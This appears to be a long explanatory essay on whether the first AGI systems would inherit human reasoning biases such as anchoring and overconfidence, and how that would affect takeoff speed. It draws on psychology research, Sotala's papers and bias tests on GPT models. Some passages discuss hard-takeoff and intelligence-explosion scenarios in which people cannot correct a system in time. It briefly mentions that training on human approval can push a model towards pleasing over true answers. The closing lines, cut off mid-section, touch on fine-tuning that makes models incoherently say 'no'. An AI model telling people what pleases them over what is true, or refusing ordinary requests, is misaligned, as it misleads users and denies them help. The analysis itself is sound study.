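# Would the First AGI Systems Have Human Reasoning Biases, and How Would That Affect Takeoff Speed?

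## What does the question ask, and where does it come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, contrast it with "narrow" AI, which reaches that level only in particular domains such as chess or arithmetic. They acknowledge that the real boundary may be less clear, and note that "AGI", unlike "human-level AI", does not imply that the intelligence resembles ours.

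A system could match people at most tasks and still think quite differently, perhaps without the mistakes people characteristically make. Would the first AGI systems make those mistakes too? The answer affects forecasts of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level general ability to far beyond it. A system that makes fewer reasoning errors than people from the start might get through that period faster. But a system that starts with human errors could improve by getting rid of them, so it is not obvious whether these errors would speed up or slow down takeoff.

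Kaj Sotala asked nearly the same question while he was a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. In *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening*, Sotala (2010) wrote that it was unclear how susceptible the first AIs would be to human biases and how easily they could improve themselves to overcome them. They might have every advantage from the start, or they might suffer from "even more severe limitations" and need much time and effort to improve. Each improvement in reasoning could lead to others, and this chain reaction might or might not produce an intelligence much greater than a human's.

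### Cognitive bias, prejudice and wrong goals

A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgement or reasoning, measured against a stated standard such as logic, probability theory or the true outcome. "Systematic" means that the errors tend to go in the same direction. For example, someone who guesses the weight of parcels too low nearly every time is biased, and averaging their guesses will not remove the error. If they guessed too high about as often as too low, they would be imprecise rather than biased, and the average of many guesses would be close to the truth.

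Anchoring is a familiar reasoning bias. Suppose a seller at a flea market asks 200 euros for a lamp. The buyer, who would have guessed 60 without seeing a price, bargains down to 120 and is pleased with the deal. The buyer's estimate has shifted towards the asking price, although the seller could have picked almost any number and it carried little information about the lamp.

Overconfidence takes longer to detect. Suppose a builder tells every client that the new kitchen is 90 percent certain to be ready on the agreed date, and only six kitchens out of ten are. A 90 percent forecast should fail one time in ten, so one late kitchen would be no evidence of overconfidence. But if the forecasts were sound and the jobs independent, four or more kitchens out of ten would be late only about once in eighty such sets of jobs. Psychologists use the word calibration for how well a person's stated confidence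 matches how often they are right, and the builder's calibration is poor.

The question about AGI and takeoff concerns only errors of reasoning. Public discussion of "AI bias" is mostly about social prejudice, such as a recruitment program that marks down women, and the standard there is fairness between groups of people. The two kinds of bias can overlap, because a person who judges a whole group by two or three acquaintances is also making an error of inference. But a system could treat every group alike and still be badly overconfident about its own experiments.

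Having the wrong goals is also different from having biases. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, adopts a definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which leaves open what the goals are. An AGI might have no cognitive biases and still pursue an end that its makers would find appalling. Much of the literature on AGI risk is mainly about this problem, with good reason, because bad goals do more damage in a system that reasons well.

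### Three possible starting points

An AGI's starting biases are the cognitive biases it has when it first reaches general ability, before it improves itself or its successors. It might start with human biases, most obviously if it were a brain emulation, or upload, which is a detailed software copy of a particular person's brain. A faithful copy of an overconfident person would also be overconfident. The AGI might instead have no biases, if its designers built its reasoning on other principles and had no reason to include biases such as anchoring. Or it might have biases unlike ours. For example, it might give more credence to any claim presented in a table, an error that would seem bizarre in a person and that its developers would not find in a textbook of human psychology.

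A real system could partly fit several of these descriptions. It could be free of anchoring, as overconfident as its builder, and prone to some bias of its own. It is therefore better to ask the question about each bias separately than about "the AGI" as a whole.

In a 2012 paper, Sotala surveys what a mind running on a computer might do better than a person, and counts biases among the human handicaps. Following the psychologist Keith Stanovich, Sotala blames failures of reasoning for bad investments, false imprisonment and even scams large enough to crash a national economy. A mind without these biases would reason more reliably than people and might exploit the biases of those it dealt with. An uploaded human mind might try to edit its biases away, while an AGI might never have them.

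An upload would have to find the bias in a copied brain and change it without damaging something else, which Sotala expects to be harder if nobody fully understands the brain by then. An AGI that never had the bias would skip this work and have the benefit from its first day. The word "might" is important, though. In 2012 one could still picture an AGI as a product of computer science with little or no resemblance to the human psyche. The leading AI systems of 2026 are language models, which developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions, reason and act. They are not uploaded brains, but they have learned from a vast quantity of human writing, including its mistakes, so they fit neither side of the contrast well.

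### Why "no biases" needs a standard

The "no biases" starting point has no definite meaning until we specify the standard for judging the reasoning, because reasoning can meet one standard and fail another. A forecaster who gives rain a 90 percent chance and dry weather a 10 percent chance is coherent, because the two probabilities add up to 100 percent. But if it rains on only 60 percent of the days with that forecast, the forecaster is poorly calibrated. An AGI could also be perfectly coherent and poorly calibrated, and whether it counts as biased would depend on which test its examiners chose.

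Limited computing power makes it harder to decide what counts as a reasoning error. Drawing on the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton, Sotala suggests that some human biases may be procedures that do the best possible job with the computational resources people have. For example, people asked how much a company will have grown in five years tend to answer an easier question, how fast it has been growing so far. This shortcut often works, but it fails when past growth cannot continue. Using it is an error by the standard of a reasoner with unlimited time, but perhaps not by the standard of the best method available to someone with ten seconds.

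An AGI will also run on finite hardware, so it will need shortcuts, though more computing power may let it do without some of ours. Extra computing would not free it from all assumptions either. Sotala reports a finding from several fields that a system must be predisposed to handle information in a way that suits its domain, because otherwise there are too many possible solutions to search. An assumption that works well in one environment can mislead in another, where it looks like a bias. In practice, "no biases" can therefore only mean no measurable error on particular tests, by a particular standard, for a given amount of computing. This claim is weaker than the phrase suggests, but experiments can check it.

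### How fast is a fast takeoff?

Bugaj and Goertzel's 2007 essay on teaching ethics to early AGI systems, *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, describes three scenarios. With capped intelligence, hardware or software restrictions keep an AGI at roughly human level or somewhat above it, and no takeoff follows. In a soft takeoff, there is no such cap, but the AGI's intelligence grows slowly enough for people to keep interacting with it and teaching it, either because developers deliberately hold it back or because its growth happens to be gradual. In a hard takeoff, the AGI passes some unknown point in its growth and then rapidly advances beyond human understanding. Guesses for how long this would take range from a few milliseconds to weeks or months.

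Sotala and Yampolskiy adopt the same three scenarios but define a hard takeoff more broadly. Bugaj and Goertzel had in mind months or less, while Sotala and Yampolskiy include anything up to a few years, reasoning that even this might be too little time for society to react properly. A two-year takeoff would therefore count as hard in the later paper but not in the earlier one, so readers who compare forecasts need to check which definition each one uses.

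The reason that Sotala and Yampolskiy give also points to a more useful dividing line than any number of months. A fast takeoff is one too quick for people to correct mistakes along the way, and a slow takeoff leaves them time to do so; "hard" and "soft" are the older names. A single takeoff can be both in turn. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a case in which AI development still needs human insight, which acts as the bottleneck. Halving the human share of the work at most doubles the pace, and everyone may feel reassured. Cutting the share from 50 percent to 1 percent would then speed things up enormously. (Their own figure is ninety-nine times; if the time taken is simply proportional to the human share, the arithmetic gives fifty.)

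They also separate several routes to a hard takeoff. Cheap hardware might already be available when the software for AGI arrives, so that thousands or millions of copies could run at once. AGIs might design faster computers, run on them, and design the next generation sooner. Biases bear most directly on the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then improve AI faster still. This loop could run across a group of AGIs as well as within one. Sotala and Yampolskiy report the view of the computer scientist John Storrs Hall, who thought that a lone AGI would do better to specialise and trade than to use its resources to rebuild itself, but that a community of trading AGIs could improve quickly as a group and leave people behind.

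Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that a mind could edit itself into an intelligence explosion only if there were powerful improvements to find that considerably raised the rate of further improvement. It is far from clear that removing a bias would do this, since a system can gain from eliminating a given bias, such as anchoring, only once.

### From design to biases, and from biases to speed

Human reasoning biases would affect takeoff speed only if the way developers build the first AGI gives it those biases, and the biases then change how fast AI progresses. Either condition could hold without the other. The first AGI might be as overconfident as humans, but this might not affect takeoff speed because the supply of chips was limiting progress. Or overconfidence might seriously damage AI research, but the first AGI might not be overconfident.

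Researchers can already study how an AI system's design affects its biases by giving existing systems the tests that psychologists give to people. Nobody has yet observed a takeoff from start to finish, so any estimate of how biases would affect its speed depends on a model of how AI progress leads to further progress. Sotala thought the speed would depend largely on how quickly hardware improves and how easy minds are to modify, and listed overcoming biases among the advantages that depend on both.

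Takeoff speed may also affect whether an AGI's biases get corrected. Bugaj and Goertzel argue that the outcome of a hard takeoff depends sensitively on initial conditions, because people get no chance to refine the system once the takeoff has begun. They were thinking mainly of the ethics an AGI starts with, but the argument also applies to its reasoning errors. People could notice that a system was overconfident and retrain it during a slow takeoff, whereas in a fast one they would have to depend on the system to detect its own overconfidence.

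### Has AGI already arrived?

People disagree about whether AGI already exists. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreeing and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales firmly disagreeing. Walsh expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a threshold, and there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

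Test results do not settle whether a system is AGI. One benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, tests whether a system can work out the goal in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, still said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

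Part of the dispute is over what "AGI" means. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, interviewed by Musser for the Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. On that view, AGI arrived several years ago. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) also argue that it does. Critics often cite the false statements of language models as evidence against this. According to Johnson's article for the University of California, Chen and colleagues reply that people also have false memories and cognitive biases, yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. If that is right, human-like errors in a system are no reason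 to deny that it is an AGI.

Some sceptics remain. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's AI system Claude. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) calls the result amazing but argues that it does not show AGI has arrived, because an exceptionally talented human had to guide the process for months.

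This disagreement matters only partly for the question about biases. Psychological tests on current models are tests on early AGI if Chen and colleagues are right. If Walsh and Marcus are right, the tests are on AGI's forerunners. They are still the best available evidence about early AGI, but how far the results carry over depends on how closely the first AGI resembles current models. Joscha Bach, another of the researchers in Musser's article, thinks that a truly intelligent system would be far more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. Such a system would have had much less human writing from which to pick up human mistakes, so results from today's language models would be a poor guide to it.

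## Which causes of human bias would a machine share?

Whether the first AGI systems start out with human biases depends on what causes those biases in people. Some causes, such as a shortage of time to think, would act on a machine too. A machine could also have a bias without its original cause, because its builders copied the result. For example, an emulated brain would keep the habits that evolution gave the original, even though nothing in a data centre rewards them.

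Sotala sorts human biases by cause into three groups: biases from limited computation or false assumptions, human-centred biases in thinking about other minds, and biases that arise because some beliefs are socially useful whether or not they are true.

### Limited computation and false assumptions

Limited computation and false assumptions are different problems, although Sotala treats them together. A reasoner with too little time or memory settles for a rough answer, while one whose assumptions do not suit its environment can go wrong however much time or hardware it has. Sotala thinks a digital mind could overcome most biases of both kinds by rewriting its rules to suit the present environment or adapting them as its computing resources grow.

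If a human bias results from limited mental capacity, people with more capacity should show less of it. Stanovich and West (1998), in *Who uses base rates and P(D/~H)?*, tested over 900 people on problems that required them to revise a probability in light of evidence. Those who revised it properly scored higher on tests of cognitive ability, and their prior beliefs distorted their reading of data less.

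In one such problem, a virus infects one person in 1,000. A test detects every infection but also gives a positive result for 5 percent of healthy people. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely are they to have the virus? The most common answer is 95 percent, but the right answer is about 2 percent, because among 1,000 people there will be one true positive and roughly 50 false ones.

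*What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) puts the correlation between intelligence and performance on a range of such reasoning tasks at roughly 0.20 to 0.35, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these figures shows that only 4 to 12 percent of the variation in performance is associated with intelligence. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne and colleagues, 2021) also reports that measures of rationality correlate positively with fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through new problems.

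Some biases hardly weaken with greater intelligence. Myside bias is the tendency to evaluate evidence in favour of what one already believes. Stanovich, West and Toplak found in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* that its size has very little relation to intelligence. According to Stanovich and West, anchoring is also largely independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of the question and so cannot notice that the anchor varies.

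Sotala takes the correlations between cognitive ability and bias as a sign that computational limits cause at least some human biases, such as overconfidence and hindsight bias (the feeling, after an event, that one knew it all along). The inference is reasonable for some biases, but overconfidence on general-knowledge questions has a negligible correlation with cognitive ability. Cleverer people may also have had more schooling in probability, which would produce the same correlation even if mental capacity had no effect. And much of the research used university students, who differ from one another far less than an AGI might differ from all of them, so we can't infer from a weak trend among them what happens far outside their range.

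The problems people get wrong also suggest that limited capacity explains only some of their errors. Suppose a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 pence, but many people answer 10 pence, including large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard. These students could easily do the sum, but they accept the first answer that comes to mind. With the virus problem, a further cause of error is that many people never learned how to combine a test result with the rarity of a disease. Stanovich and West therefore separate failures of process from gaps in knowledge.

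Human bias here has at least three causes that a machine might or might not share: small capacity, the habit of stopping early, and missing knowledge. A system trained on a library's worth of statistics would not lack the knowledge, but it could still fail the virus problem by stopping early if it had picked up that habit.

### Shortcuts that suit a limited mind

Some psychologists have built a detailed theory on the idea, which Sotala also mentions, that some biases are the best a limited mind can do. Lieder (2020) defines human rationality as reasoning with strategies that make the best possible use of the mind's limited resources. The name for this is resource rationality, and Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give it a mathematical form. Somewhat simplified, the best shortcut for a given situation is the one that maximises

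expected value of the resulting answer − expected cost of the time and mental resources used.

The idea comes from AI research in the 1980s and 1990s, when computer scientists studied how to design programs for machines that have limited hardware and must act in real time. They called a program "bounded-optimal" if no other program that the same machine could run would do better. Lieder and Griffiths apply this standard to brains, but it was defined for machines, so it applies to an AGI unchanged.

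On this account, anchoring could be a sensible way to save effort. A person starts from the first number available and adjusts it step by step. Each adjustment takes time and, on average, improves the estimate less than the one before. The person stops when another adjustment would take more time than the improvement is worth, which leaves the estimate somewhat too close to the starting number.

Suppose the right estimate for the lamp with the 200-euro price tag is 60 euros. The buyer starts 140 euros too high, and each step of thought halves the remaining error. The first step improves the estimate by 70 euros, the second by 35 and the third by 17.50. If each step takes effort that the buyer would pay 20 euros to avoid, only the first two are worth taking, and the buyer stops at 95 euros. If the buyer would pay only 2 cents to avoid a step, twelve steps are worth taking, and the final estimate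 is about 60.03 euros, with almost no anchoring left.

But this happens only if the reasoner recalculates when to stop. A machine that had learned from people to stop after two steps would also answer 95, however fast it was. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly settled the best stopping point in advance, so people don't have to calculate it each time. They note that a large enough change in a mind's constraints may call for a new analysis. Moving from a brain to a data centre would be a large change.

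In one line of work on planning, people achieved about 86 percent of the best possible trade-off between the quality of their decisions and the time spent, and chose the same mental step as the resource-rational strategy about 55 percent of the time. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people really are. When a prediction fails, researchers may also revise their assumptions about how much time and effort thinking takes, and with enough freedom to do so, they could make a great many errors look optimal. The theory makes a strong case that some biases are good shortcuts, but whether any particular bias is one has to be tested.

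Lieder and Griffiths explain many shortcuts as trading some accuracy for less effort. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) go further in *Homo Heuristicus*, arguing that ignoring information can make a judgement more accurate, even for a reasoner that can think without effort.

One of their examples is a rule called "take-the-best". To guess which of two cities has the larger population, a person using the rule checks clues in order of past reliability, such as whether each city has a team in the top football league. They choose the city favoured by the first clue that distinguishes the two and ignore the remaining clues. Across 20 data sets on various subjects, take-the-best used 2.4 clues on average, while multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs every clue, used 7.7. Regression fitted the known cases better, but take-the-best was more accurate on new ones.

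The explanation lies in a formula from statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the gap between the truth and a method's average answer over many possible samples of data. Variance is how much the answers differ from sample to sample, and noise is the part that nobody can predict. Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with an invented place whose temperature over the year follows a cubic curve. They fit curves of different flexibility to 30 noisy readings. A quadratic cannot bend enough to match the true curve, so it is biased. A polynomial of degree 10 can match it and is unbiased, but it predicts less accurately than the quadratic because it also fits the noise in whichever 30 readings it gets.

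### When a good shortcut becomes a bad one

A smaller example shows how more data affects such a shortcut. Suppose a walk to the station takes 30 minutes on average, with a variance of 9 (a standard deviation of three minutes). Someone who does not know the average times one walk and uses the result as an estimate. This estimate is unbiased, so its mean squared error equals its variance, 9.

The walker also has a prior guess of 32 minutes, which is off by 2. If the walker averages the timed walk and the guess, half of the guess's error gets into the answer, so the bias is 1. Halving the weight on the timed walk divides its variance by four, from 9 to 2.25. The mean squared error is 1² + 2.25 = 3.25. Adding a known kind of bias has cut the error by almost two-thirds.

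If the walker has 100 timed walks, their average has a variance of 9/100 = 0.09, which is also its mean squared error. If the walker still uses the shortcut of taking the midpoint between that average and the old guess, the variance falls to 0.0225 but the bias is still 1, so the mean squared error rises to about 1.02, more than eleven times as large.

| | One timed walk | 100 timed walks |
|---|---|---|
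| Error of the unbiased estimate | 9 | 0.09 |
| Error after averaging with the guess | 3.25 | about 1.02 |

The shortcut stops helping at about seven walks. A walker who knew roughly how unreliable the guess was would do better by adjusting its weight to the number of walks, from about 69 percent with one walk to about 2 percent with 100. The harm comes from keeping the weight fixed as the data grow. A machine that inherited the habit of splitting the difference would have a human bias that was once a good rule, and the habit would reduce its accuracy more as it gathered more data.

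Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that one method may be more accurate on small samples and another on large ones. They describe a dispute over whether this happens in the city problem. Chater, Oaksford and colleagues compared take-the-best with several complex methods, including a neural network. They found that take-the-best matched or beat the others when the methods could learn from up to 40 percent of the cities, and did worse when they could learn from more. Brighton then reran the comparison, testing the methods only on cities they had not learned from, and take-the-best was more accurate than the others at every sample size.

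An AGI's biases would also depend on whether it had plenty of data or only plenty of computing power. It could have a huge amount of computing power and still face questions on which there is very little evidence, such as whether a new training method will work at a scale nobody has tried. More thinking does not reduce the variance of a single observation. On such questions, even a very capable machine would do well to rely on prior guesses and simple rules, and its answers would show systematic errors when those guesses were wrong.

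### Treating other minds as human

Sotala's group of human-centred biases concerns how people think about minds unlike their own. People tend to imagine God, or an AI, as having roughly human abilities and limits, even when explicitly told not to. Sotala attributes this to evolution. Other people were perhaps the most important thing for our ancestors to predict, and because nobody can observe beliefs or intentions directly, the brain evolved ways to infer them from subtle cues. It applies these to any mind it meets. It also seems to use itself as a model to some extent, since the systems for thinking about others overlap with those for thinking about oneself. This can fail even when people predict their own behaviour in a different mood, as when calm people overestimate how much self-control they will have when angry or aroused.

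An AGI with no human ancestry would lack brain systems specialised for reading people. It might start with no efficient way to predict human behaviour, which Sotala counts as a disadvantage. But it could still have a machine-centred bias much like the human one, because assuming that everyone else is like oneself does not require a human brain. For example, an AGI could overestimate how consistently people pursue their goals because it pursued its own consistently.

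Sotala expects people and digital minds to have difficulty predicting each other, but also expects both to improve with experience. If digital minds can easily modify themselves, however, they may change too fast for people's experience to keep up. An AGI would face the same problem in predicting another AGI, including a successor it designs. If it assumes that the successor will reason as it does, it will make the kind of mistakes people now make about AI.

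### Beliefs that win allies

A belief can be useful to its holder without being true. Someone who sincerely expects to succeed finds it easier to recruit supporters, so evolution may have favoured people who overrated their chances. Sotala also mentions the possibility that human reasoning may mostly supply respectable arguments for what a person already feels, rather than check beliefs. If so, a mind without this tendency could be "immensely more effective" at finding correct theories.

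In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, the blogger Kaura responds to the writers Kevin Kelly and Erik Hoel, who argued that trade-offs between mental abilities would keep AI from far surpassing people. Kaura replies that many human trade-offs exist because people are social animals. A social animal can benefit from being likeable and relying on others' intelligence, but some of what makes a person likeable works directly against accurate reasoning, a trade-off that a designed system does not need to make.

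Both arguments depend on an evolutionary explanation that is hard to test, and the word "immensely" goes well beyond the evidence. But the explanation fits the fact that myside bias is independent of intelligence. More intelligent people should slant evidence less if the cause is an inability to weigh it fairly, but there is no reason to expect this if people slant evidence because it serves their standing in a group.

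A machine would share this cause of bias if anything in its development or situation rewarded persuasive beliefs over true ones. Sotala describes copies of a single mind that share one goal and have no self-interest. These copies would not need to persuade one another, so the cause would be absent among them. But when an AGI depends on human approval, developers who reward answers that people like bring back some of the pressure that acted on our ancestors, perhaps unintentionally.

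### Brain emulation

How the causes carry over depends on how people build the AGI. Brain emulation is the easiest route to judge, because a faithful copy of a brain would begin with biases from all three groups. An emulated scientist would still anchor on the first number in a report, imagine other minds as human and want the good opinion of colleagues.

Sotala notes that a mind running at twice human speed might experience two seconds for each of ours. An emulation on faster hardware would therefore have more time to reconsider before a deadline, and could catch some errors that a hurried person would miss. But its working memory would be no larger unless someone altered the copied brain, and it would still tend to stop at the first plausible answer. Extra time would probably not have helped the students who answered 10 pence, since they could have checked their answer in a few seconds.

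### Hand-designed algorithms

On this route, people write down the principles of reasoning and can use any algorithm that works, whether or not anything like it occurs in a brain. They have no reason to build in a wish for status or a special system for reading human faces, so the social and human-centred causes described above mostly do not apply.

Limited computation is a cause of bias that a machine would share. Gigerenzer and Brighton give the example of chess, which has a perfect strategy that no computer or person can find because there are too many possibilities. Most interesting problems are like this, so engineers rely on shortcuts just as brains do. A commenter on Kaura's post, who has a background in statistics, adds that no algorithm can sort a list in fewer than a certain number of steps, and that anyone can learn only so much from a given amount of noisy data. These limits apply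 to every reasoner, though a machine may reach a far higher level of performance before they constrain it.

A machine would also have false assumptions, but they would come from its designers or its algorithm. Their number would depend on whether general intelligence rests on a compact theory, like relativity, or on a large collection of special tricks, a question Sotala leaves open. With a compact theory, the designers might be able to list their assumptions and check them. An AGI built from many tricks would contain many rules that each work in one domain and fail in another, so it would have plenty of biases, though few would need to resemble ours.

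### Brain-like learning

Designers might also copy the way the brain learns without copying any particular brain. The result would be a new mind that learns as humans do, but from its own experience. This route is the hardest to judge because psychologists have not settled which human biases come from the learning mechanism and which come from experience.

Shortcuts built into the learning mechanism would probably carry over. If brains reach estimates by adjusting from a starting value, a system that worked the same way would anchor to some degree. Rules that people learn from experience would depend on what the system experienced, so it could learn rules that suit its own environment and have fewer outdated assumptions than we do. The social biases are the most uncertain. If people are born with a tendency to overrate themselves, designers could leave it out, provided they could find it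 and nothing else depended on it. If children instead learn it by seeing confidence rewarded, the system would learn it wherever confidence was rewarded. Sotala warns that specialised mental systems need not be genetically determined or sit in one place in the brain, so designers could not count on finding a separate part to omit.

### Language models: imitation or prediction?

Language models are first trained to predict text, which developers call pretraining. Post-training then shapes their behaviour with examples and rewards. A model can learn human biases from the text people wrote, even if the causes of those biases never acted on it. For example, a model had no ancestors who needed allies, but it can still learn biases that humans evolved because their ancestors did.

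There is a simple argument that a model trained on human text will copy human errors. People who have just seen a high price write down high estimates, so a model that learns to continue their text learns to put high estimates after high prices. This argument applies more strongly to biases than to other mistakes. Suppose a thousand people see a lamp with a 200-euro price tag and write down what they think it is worth. Their estimates scatter widely around 100 euros, but the right figure is 60. A model that answers with the centre of these estimates removes the scatter but keeps the whole 40-euro bias. It could therefore be more consistent than almost any of the people it learned from and still be exactly as biased as they are on average.

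Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that "imitate" is the wrong word for what language models are trained to do, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Someone who picks the primes 89 and 97 can easily multiply them and write "8,633 = 89 × 97", but a reader who has seen only "8,633 =" must factor the number to predict what comes next. (Yudkowsky does not expect language models to manage this for large primes.) The results section of a scientific paper is a more realistic example. The scientists only had to record what happened in the experiment, but a model predicting the results has to work out what happened without having seen it.

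Language models, in Yudkowsky's words, "are being trained to *predict* human error", which does not necessarily make them equally prone to it. An actress who knows someone well enough to foresee their mistakes can likewise make those mistakes on stage without being as prone to them herself. Yudkowsky concludes that pretraining does not cap a model at human ability, and that it would be surprising if a model trained on such a different task ended up thinking as people do.

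Several readers objected to the post's reasoning. One argued that brains also work partly by predicting what their senses will report next, and that predicting sensory input perfectly would be just as hard as predicting text perfectly, so it makes no sense to call one task harder without saying how well each must be done. Yudkowsky replied that the post was meant only to rebut the claim that a system trained on human text can never become more capable than the people who wrote it. According to *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, people are predictors in the same sense that language models are. If so, knowing a system's training task is not enough to tell how it thinks. That weakens both the inference that a system has our biases because it learned by predicting us and Yudkowsky's inference that its thinking would be unlike ours.

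Yudkowsky's narrower claim that the prediction task doesn't limit a model to human ability holds up. It does less to show that a model would be free of human biases, because a model imitating people still has to reproduce their mistakes. Suppose that most people in the training text who meet the bat-and-ball problem answer 10 pence. The best prediction is then 10 pence, even if the model could easily do the sum. The model may be able to give the better answer, but whether users get it depends on which character the model plays, and post-training has a large influence on that.

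Predicting a bias does not always take superior insight either. To predict an anchored estimate fairly well, a model only needs to have learned that people's estimates drift towards the last number they saw. It does not need to know the true value or that the drift is an error. A model can predict prime factors or experimental results well only by getting at the truth, but systematic human errors are among the easier patterns to learn because they are regular.

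The two arguments therefore suggest that whether a model shares human errors depends on the subject. Those errors should weaken where the training text records outcomes, such as measurements, match results and final sale prices, because prediction then rewards a model for being right. If the text contains only people's opinions, prediction rewards the model for matching them. The text also includes a great deal of psychology and statistics, so a model will have read explanations of anchoring and of the virus problem, and it should rarely lack the relevant knowledge. It may still fail to apply that knowledge, as people do even after taking a course in probability.

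A language model also has causes of bias that people lack. Yudkowsky observes that people may spend hours composing a passage that a model must predict in a few hundred steps of computation, so the model needs shortcuts of its own. Another commenter, citing the AI researcher Yann LeCun, described how errors could build up. A model annotating a chess game might write that the queen had been captured when it had not. The model would then treat the capture as fact, because the chess books it learned from rarely contain such mistakes, and the rest of its annotation would follow from the error. The commenter believed that this would prevent long chains of sound reasoning. Claude's part in the months of work on the Riemann hypothesis makes that a poor forecast, but giving too much credence to one's own earlier words is still a plausible bias, similar to anchoring except that the model supplies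 the anchor.

Most of this debate concerns a model that has only learned to predict text. One reader who revisited Yudkowsky's post in 2024 called that question academic, because developers had by then added synthetic data and training on human feedback. Current systems have had far more such training, which can suppress the biases they took from text or introduce new ones. Theory gives good grounds to expect a mixture of biases that people share and write down without correction, weaker versions of biases that recorded outcomes contradict, and biases that no person has. Finding out how large each part is requires testing the models.

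## Do today's leading AI systems reason with human biases?

Leading AI systems have some human biases, seem nearly free of others, and have a few that people lack. Early language models made humanlike mistakes. Later models appeared to stop making them, but researchers then found further errors by asking different questions.

### Early tests on GPT-3

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on twelve short problems, many from famous psychology experiments. One describes a politically active woman, Linda, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller and an active feminist. The second cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but people often choose it, and so did GPT-3. It also gave the tempting wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem. It got six of the twelve problems right,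 and its six errors were all ones people commonly make.

Binz and Schulz still doubted that GPT-3 reasoned like a person, because its training text probably included these problems or similar ones. It solved a logic puzzle that most people get wrong, about which of four cards to turn over, but picked the wrong cards when they listed the same four in a different order. They also told it that 85 percent of a city's taxis were green and 15 percent blue, and asked how likely it was that a taxi in an accident was black. GPT-3 answered 20 percent. When they garbled the bat-and-ball problem so that the bat cost a dollar more than itself, GPT-3 still answered that the ball cost 10 cents.

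GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than people on more than 13,000 choices between gambles, where a memorised answer would help less. It also showed three of six biases that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found in people, including a preference for a sure payment over a gamble worth slightly more on average.

### Errors that appeared and then vanished

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, used 200 new problems instead of the famous originals. Of these, 150 were puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, and 50 were questions with a false assumption, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. The models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and about 450 people answered some of the same problems. On the puzzles, the results were:

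| | Tempting wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 38% |
| GPT-3 (its latest version) | 80% | 5% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 0% | 96% |

The smallest models almost never gave the tempting answer, because they could barely follow the question. GPT-1, for example, answered "a lot" when asked for a number of days.

This seemed to suggest that AGI would not have human reasoning biases. Models had begun making human errors when they became able to understand the puzzles and stopped when they became able to solve them, so a still more capable system should not make them either. GPT-4 got 88 percent of the puzzles right even when told to give only the shortest possible answer, so it did not depend on writing out its reasoning.

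That conclusion went further than the evidence. The puzzles came in three types, and all those of one type share a single trick. GPT-3 solved 2 percent of the puzzles about how long machines or workers take, but 92 percent after it was given two solved examples. Hagendorff and colleagues thought it likely that ChatGPT's training data included enough similar puzzles. Training on similar puzzles explains less about the results on questions with false assumptions, which vary much more. GPT-4 identified the false assumption in 88 percent of those questions, compared with 26 percent for people, so something more general than a memorised trick had probably improved as well.

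The choice of problems was a bigger limitation. Each had an easily checked right answer, so developers could notice errors and train them away. An anchored estimate is harder to notice because it looks like any other estimate unless someone repeats the question with a different anchor. Models could therefore have stopped making errors on these puzzles while still making many others.

### Answering "no" to both questions

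A model can contradict itself about moral dilemmas even though they have no agreed right answers. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. Someone who answers "no" to both "Do you leave the call to help?" and "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" has given incoherent advice, whatever their moral views.

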